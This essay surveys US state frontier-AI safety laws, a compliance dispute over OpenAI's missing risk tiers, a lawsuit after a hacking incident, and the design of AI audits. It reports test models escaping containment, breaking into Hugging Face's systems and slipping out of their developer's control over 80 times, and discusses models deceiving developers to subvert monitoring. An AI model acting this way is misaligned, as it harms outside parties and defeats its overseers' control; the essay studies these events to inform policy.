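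A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, and managing the risks of using its models internally. The statute does not specify the thresholds or how strong the safeguards should be. A developer can change its framework without approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

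The law concerns only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

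When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, with their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about following its framework, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith.

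Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

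These protections are strong but narrow. An engineer who noticed a test model on the open internet might not qualify if managing such risks was not part of their job, though California's general whistleblower law could still apply. The act also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

A large developer that violates its own framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a prohibited statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaches a duty but does not risk this fine.

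### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The version the legislature had passed in June went further than California's SB 53. According to Lawfare, it would have required developers spending at least $100 million on training to have "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, regardless of what they had promised in their own protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to the California law.

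The amended act is stricter than California's in some respects. When Hochul signed it, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one had occurred, and that repeat violations could bring penalties of up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Financial supervisors are used to examining companies regularly, so they may be better suited to this work than an emergency-response agency.

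Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Its definitions, thresholds and structure closely track those of the California and New York laws, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two laws.

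| State | Enacted | Takes effect | Yearly independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2025 | January 2026 | Not required |
| New York | December 2025 | January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois | July 2026 | January 2027 | Required from January 2028 |

New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The centre notes that Illinois auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. Such an audit could reveal that a developer had skipped a promised test, but not that it should have promised a better one.

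In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated. That helps developers, who can prepare largely the same documents for each state, but a weakness in California's definitions is also likely to reappear in other states.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supports the common approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is Kaplow's argument about rules that soon go out of date. A developer can revise its framework in weeks, while a legislature may need years to revise a list of tests. But this also means that the developer can quickly change the text that is supposed to bind it.

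### The missing risk tiers

The clearest test of SB 53 so far concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026. OpenAI said the document explains how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", and named both the California act and the European Code of Practice. The framework's section on "risk tiers" has four headings: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

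Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's framework commits the company to assessing each new model in all four categories and giving it a tier from one to three in each. Each tier requires particular safeguards.

In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not done this for any major model since publishing the framework. It pointed to the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in early September. The safety reports for these models had no section on any of the four categories and mentioned no tiers, so twelve ratings were missing.

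OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how those practices fit specific regulatory requirements.

This reply is more convincing for some categories than for others. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level under its Preparedness Framework, so readers did learn how dangerous the company thought the model was. But according to the Midas Project, the framework contains no assessment for loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI gave the public no rating, under any heading, for the risk that its own models had demonstrated that summer.

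The allegation rests on what OpenAI published, so the company may have assigned tiers internally. If it did, it could argue that it followed its framework, but it would have to explain why its safety reports left out the results, since SB 53 requires a summary of them. If it assigned no tiers, its conduct would be harder to defend, because the statute penalises a failure to follow the framework even when nobody is harmed.

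The European Code includes harmful manipulation among its risks. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, and manipulation is not among its three routes to catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore argue that its promise about manipulation is not enforceable in California, and such arguments are likely when one document serves two legal systems.

Even so, this dispute is easier to judge than the Midas Project's earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model OpenAI released in February, because anyone can look for a tier in a safety report. The earlier complaint depended on whether a high cyber rating alone required extra safeguards. According to Fortune, OpenAI maintained that they were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to operate independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. To resolve that dispute,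 a court would have to interpret an ambiguous sentence and then assess the model.

The possible penalty is small. The statute does not define what counts as one violation, so a court that accepted the whole allegation might count three, one for each release, or twelve, one for each missing rating. The maximum penalty would be $3 million or $12 million. For a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, even $12 million is only 0.06% of turnover, far below the AI Act's limit of 3%. Most of the pressure to comply would have to come from customers, staff or politicians.

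California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August, but it concerned the Hugging Face incident. He served a subpoena on the company at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly. That monitoring could include the missing tiers. However, Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI was over the hacking.

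### Why the incidents of summer 2026 fell outside the reporting rules

Under SB 53's four-part definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI did not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Type of incident | How it applies to the break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | The models attacked someone else's systems, and nobody was reported hurt |
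| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The damage would have to exceed $1 billion, or the casualties 50 |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but without reported injuries |
| A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Arguable, depending on whether the models deceived OpenAI and how much the risk rose |

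Three of the four types require serious physical or financial harm. Only the fourth can cover a near miss, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. This exclusion might not have applied, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. But the state would still have had to show that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI itself.

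This definition is poorly suited to learning from accidents. Aviation and nuclear authorities collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Under SB 53, the state may have no record of a model that breaks into a hospital's network and harms nobody.

The act's other duties did not fill the gap. A developer has to publish a safety report only when it deploys a model, and giving a model to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment. The developer's framework must, however, cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. If a developer promised in its framework to contain its test models and failed to do so, the attorney general could in principle seek a penalty for the broken promise, even though nobody had to report the escape.

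In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to keep models from bypassing a company's internal controls.

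OpenAI proposed to define serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" makes this much broader than the present law, since no injury or billion-dollar loss would be necessary. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly count. But the definition leaves out a model that takes over its own developer's systems, and probably one that uses up a stranger's computing power. OpenAI's recent experience makes it a useful source of amendments, but it also has reason to prefer a definition that excludes some of its own incidents.

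### The lawsuit under older laws

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

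These laws are much more general. California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices of every kind, and a public nuisance can be anything that endangers a community's health or safety. The state therefore doesn't need to show that the incident was reportable or that OpenAI broke a published framework. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could matter far more to OpenAI than a $1 million penalty.

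OpenAI answered that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This is the unfairness we would expect if the arbitrariness claim is right. Neither law specifies how securely a developer must contain a test model, and other developers' models also got out. The objection is weaker against the deception part of the complaint, because there the state compares OpenAI's conduct with its own public assurances that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring.

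The complaint also contains information that had not come out under SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the number is roughly right, the state learned the most important safety information of the year through an investigation, after an incident that OpenAI itself had chosen to make public.

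### Whether the law rewards promising less

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini and Nolan that under SB 53 it is "totally up to" the companies to choose their rules. A developer can therefore lower its legal exposure by promising less.

So OpenAI could respond to the allegation by deleting the tiers. It would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but California could not reject the change as long as the framework still described an approach to all ten subjects. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project objects that companies write the "largely inadequate" standards themselves and also judge their own compliance. It tracked changes to company policies and found that companies tend to weaken or abandon commitments that conflict with a release. The Midas Project campaigns on this issue, so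 its choice of cases may not be representative, but Anthropic's rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy fits the pattern.

Several things make such a retreat less attractive. Employees and journalists can compare the old text with the new one. Developers also have a reason to keep a detailed framework if they want to look responsible to governments and large customers. OpenAI's framework must also satisfy the European Code, which requires signatories to define tiers of systemic risk. If OpenAI removed its tiers to reduce its exposure in California, it would weaken its position with the AI Office, which can impose far larger fines. The Code therefore sets part of the minimum that California left out, but only for developers that have signed it, so the others have more freedom to retreat.

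The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which mostly does not forbid bad investments but makes companies disclose what they are selling so that the public can judge for itself. This approach is limited when the people at risk cannot act on the disclosure. An investor who reads an alarming disclosure can decline to invest, but Hugging Face could not have opted out of OpenAI's tests even if it had read the company's framework carefully.

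### The defence that disclosure comes first

Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to learn what stricter rules should require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets legislators start at once by making developers, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check the developers' claims.

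Brookings, another think tank, similarly expects disclosure to create the "information infrastructure" for future policy. The boiler code offers some support for this, since engineers could write precise limits only after decades of recorded explosions. Published frameworks also let legislators compare how several developers handle the same risk. If most developers already run a test, a law requiring it will cost little and will be hard to call unreasonable.

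But the defence depends on the law producing the evidence, and its first year was disappointing in this respect. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's incidents voluntarily. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must publish a yearly summary from January 2027, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so other developers may learn little from it about how a particular failure happened.

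SB 53 also relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but the act gives it no explicit power to inspect a company or test a model. The attorney general can investigate, but according to his complaint he has had great difficulty getting answers from OpenAI. The EU's AI Office has much stronger investigative powers.

Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure developers report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They also say officials can make some choices without a new law, such as how much detail a framework must contain. If the state required measurable thresholds, developers would gain less from vague promises, although a developer might challenge the state's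 authority to set that requirement.

SB 53 has increased accountability, even if the penalty is low and no court has yet ruled on the Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI. Before the law, the Midas Project could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a voluntary promise. It can now ask the attorney general to enforce that promise, and OpenAI has to defend its compliance with a statute.

### SB 1047 and the case for outside criteria

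California nearly adopted a different kind of law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, the senator who later wrote SB 53. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own safety protocols permitted the release.

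SB 1047 included a standard that developers could not lower by rewriting their own safety frameworks. But that standard, "unreasonable risk", is open-ended, which makes it less predictable than a framework the developer wrote itself.

SB 1047 also had much larger maximum penalties than SB 53. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum in SB 53.

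Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Critics described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also argued that the fixed threshold could become obsolete, and that the law would then burden routine development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations too, though it requires a state agency to recommend updates every year.

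The Carnegie Endowment observed that later state bills moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of this controversy. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that pressure from the technology industry also weakened SB 53 before it passed.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener now says Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. He has a good case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model had acted on its own in a way no user had requested, even if no one had yet been hurt. Agents that escape a test and break into another company come much closer to that description than to anything in SB 53. It is much less clear whether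 SB 1047 would have prevented the escape, because OpenAI might have considered its test environment a reasonable precaution.

At the federal level, Senator Mark Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board. Such a board could improve on the state laws in two ways. If it set the thresholds itself, developers would gain nothing by promising less. If it could examine models before release, it would not have to rely on the developer's own summary. Both tasks would require staff able to test the most advanced models.

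### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can bar the states from regulating a subject altogether. Lawyers call this preemption. The technology industry and the Trump administration have wanted it for AI, arguing mainly that fifty different sets of rules would slow development.

Attempts to preempt state AI laws have had little success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That November, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general signed a letter opposing an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes the letter and objects to a further attempt through the Federal Communications Commission, which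 regulates broadcasting and telecoms.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still has to persuade judges that a particular law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government actively opposes state regulation of frontier AI, but it also reports signs of a consensus on requiring safety frameworks, including similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

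The states have meanwhile passed their own laws. By July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* described a "de facto national framework" emerging from the states instead of the federal government. In September, White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* reported that policymakers and developers were still divided over federal safeguards. The White House accord later that month created no legal duties, so it contains little that a court could find in conflict with SB 53. In November, Ziosi and colleagues described the federal government as still grappling with the questions that California's law had begun to address.

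California's legislators wrote SB 53 to accommodate a future federal law. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that opted for the federal standard and then broke it would also be violating the California act. Developers could therefore file one kind of report while California kept a role in enforcement.

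Under another clause, which may prove more important, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a contract's secrecy terms made it impossible for a developer to publish its risk assessments, the developer could argue that the contract takes priority. The federal government buys AI from several leading developers, so it may be able to narrow California's law in particular cases without a vote in Congress.

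## Audits and who answers for the auditor

Under the American state laws, officials rely mainly on the developer itself to tell them whether it followed its safety framework. In an audit, an outsider checks a company's conduct or systems against stated criteria. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. But the company being audited is usually the auditor's customer.

An audit needs five things to work.

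| Part of the audit | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The auditor can describe the company's conduct but cannot say whether it passed |
| Access to evidence | The auditor judges only what the company chose to show |
| Independent judgement | The auditor has a reason to overlook problems |
| A report that reaches outsiders | The company can bury a bad result |
| Someone who must act on the report | The company can read the criticism and carry on |

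*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that outside audits are better than internal ones but still need credible standards. It calls for a permanent board to keep those standards up to date, since a standard written for one version of ChatGPT may be inadequate for the version released a year later.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

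New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool and must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

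The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's rate is 80% of the men's, an "impact ratio" of 0.8. That just satisfies the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the city's law.

The law leaves much else open. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors have to work out for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

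For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

Wright and colleagues explain why their findings do not establish that about 95% of the employers broke the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Each employer decides for itself whether it does any of these things. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using identical software does not.

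If the public cannot find an employer's report, the employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report where nobody would find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

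Some employers may also be hiding bad results. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Withholding an audit can make financial sense, because the city's penalty for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published disparity could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

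The published figures fit that explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market score below that. Employers with good results had little to lose by publishing them, so the public record probably makes hiring software look fairer than it is.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total by 11 auditors. In this larger collection, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did not hide every unfavourable result. But many of the audits were poor evidence. Some auditors used randomly generated scores instead of data from real applicants, and in another case the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

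An even more common problem, found in 83% of the audits, was that the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose that the example above had another 50 applicants, all women who had not stated their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the women's true rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.53. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90 out of 150, or 60%, and the ratio would rise to 1.2.

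Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, which is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, 28% could have been. An auditor could follow the city's rules and still publish a ratio that is little help in judging whether the tool discriminates.

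There are also signs of comfortable relations between auditors and clients. Nearly all the employers with reports for 2023 and 2024 used the same auditor in both years. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its tests, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it reported a failure. Clients may have chosen not to publish failures, so this doesn't prove the auditor was lenient.

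### The audit of the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller to the hotline was told to take the complaint to the employer.

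The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available.

Those 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the review posed a risk to employers that had published imperfect audits but not to those that had published none.

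The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to search for violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but under this law it would see little such evidence unless it looked for it.

It is unclear whether the department can investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no proactive investigatory powers, while the Comptroller found that it may act without a complaint but rarely does. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells Local Law 144 audits and would profit from stricter enforcement, expect the changes to make enforcement more consistent. The department as a whole has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and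 staff, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An employer in New York chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

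Gujarat already required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a common pool. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some of the plants without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

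Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where an auditor would put a false figure meant to look plausible.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that had not hired them, so they were evidently able to take accurate readings.

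The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, a moderate improvement relative to how widely emissions vary between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment by the regulator. Better audits might have achieved much less if no authority had been able to punish the pollution they revealed.

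The researchers assigned the plants at random, so their experiment is much stronger evidence than a history of one scandal. But they changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much each change mattered. For example, paying auditors from a common pool might achieve little without the repeat measurements.

Pollution is also easier to audit than AI safety. The law set a numerical limit, and a second technician could repeat the measurement with the same instruments. Another team could similarly rerun a test of a model's hacking ability if the developer kept that version of the model, but it would be harder to recheck an auditor's opinion that a developer's safeguards were "adequate". Random assignment also requires several competent auditors, and there may not yet be enough for the most advanced models.

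### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material it had declared. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. EU law required an outside body to certify the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do it.

TÜV's inspectors visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. They announced every visit beforehand, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. The inspectors never examined the company's business records, which could have revealed that it was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

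TÜV considered itself a victim of the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to investigate signs that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent. TÜV had a commercial reason not to annoy its customer, but the audit rules were also so weak that even a stricter certifier might have missed the fraud.

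The EU has since tightened those rules. Certifiers of medical devices must now visit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years, and national authorities supervise the certifiers more closely.

Manheim and colleagues recommend auditing how a company develops its AI models as well as the finished models, because some dangers, such as tampering with the training data, may not be visible in the result. This is sensible, but PIP's certifier concentrated on the process and missed a fault that testing the product would have found. An auditor of an AI developer could make the same mistake by reading the company's rules for isolating models during testing without checking whether a model can get out.

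### Enron and the public overseer of auditors

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron was hiding debts and overstating its profits, and it went bankrupt in December 2001.

When Enron collapsed, the American accounting profession largely policed itself, with large firms reviewing one another's quality controls. About a month later, Andersen, Enron's auditor, announced that Deloitte had just reviewed its controls and found them satisfactory. Deloitte had the expertise to judge a rival, but its rivals also reviewed Deloitte, which may have given it a reason to be lenient.

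In 2002 WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited, admitted to an even larger fraud. Within weeks Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Any firm that audits an American listed company must register with the board, which inspects the largest firms every year and can fine them or bar them from such work. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board, and listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy.

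A company still pays its own auditor. But a committee of its independent directors now has to choose the auditor, which can no longer sell the company many of the other services that made Enron so lucrative for Andersen.

In 2023 the board's inspectors still found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But the board regularly finds fault with the largest firms, which makes it a better overseer than Deloitte was of Andersen.

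### California's registered auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets rules for their conduct. SB 813 lets the state officially designate selected auditors. The table compares California's arrangement with the earlier ones.

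| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can punish the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the experiment | The plant | The plant | The state regulator |
| Gujarat during the experiment | Chance | A common pool | The state regulator, with repeat measurements as evidence |
| PIP's certifier | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | National authorities and courts |
| American listed companies since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | A public board |
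| New York's Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | Nobody under that law, which puts duties only on employers |
| California from 2029 | Normally the audited company | Normally the audited company | A state agency, or the licensing board for accountants |

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the text of the first law, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check of whether a developer follows its safety framework probably counts, since SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon fits the definition less well, so some organisations that test advanced models may not have to register.

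Registered auditors may not audit their own work, or take on a client if a financial or other relationship would compromise their independence. They may not staff an audit with anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not negotiate a job with the client until they have finished.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a client for a year after the audit. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee tightened the restrictions on such moves in 2025, but the final law lets an auditor take a job with a client the day after submitting a favourable report.

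The auditor must describe any deficiencies, state whether the company followed the internal safety rules within the scope of the audit, and list significant gaps in the auditor's access. The last requirement is valuable because, if it had applied to PIP's audits, TÜV would have had to state that it had not seen evidence it needed. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. A company could withhold a bad report, as some New York employers seem to have done.

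Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving them a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. For licensed accountants, the state accountancy board investigates instead.

Removal could strongly deter an auditor with many clients. Suppose an auditor has 20 clients that pay the same fee, and a client that receives a bad report always leaves. The auditor then loses one client if it gives an honest bad report, but loses all 20 if it gives a false good report and the agency discovers it. Honesty is more profitable if the chance of discovery is above one in 20. For an auditor that specialises in frontier developers and has only three clients, the chance has to be above one in three. There are so few of these developers that their auditors may find it very hard to give up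 even one.

The agency also has no duty to repeat any of the auditors' work. It can investigate reports of misconduct, but the people most likely to know about a lenient audit are the auditor and a satisfied client. AB 1405 does protect auditors' employees who report violations.

### What stays voluntary

SB 813 goes further for auditors that want official recognition. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies may pay them at market rates, but payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a false statement in a report.

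Banning payment by result does not stop leniency by itself, because a developer can pay the same fee whatever the auditor finds and still replace a strict auditor the next year. The Gujarat experiment removed this incentive to be lenient.

SB 813 does not require any company to use a designated organisation, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier version, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would also have let auditors assess models against an "advanced safety standard" and given a role to a state commission, which the final law omits. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but many AI risks have no such standards yet.

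Illinois will require large developers to be audited, while California will regulate auditors but not require anyone to hire one. The combination might be useful for a developer that operates in both states, but only if both sets of rules cover the same auditor's work.

### The Business Software Alliance's objection

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, opposed both bills. In August, BSA (2026) said the bills "put the cart before the horse" because AI standards were still developing. In a letter later that month, BSA wrote that California was preparing to approve auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit or what auditors should examine.

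This is a reasonable objection to the order in which California has acted. Official approval can make an auditor look more competent than it is, and SB 813 requires no minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of an auditor's methods, though the agency could still include these in its criteria. But if California waited for mature standards before supervising auditors, companies would rely on unsupervised auditors in the meantime.

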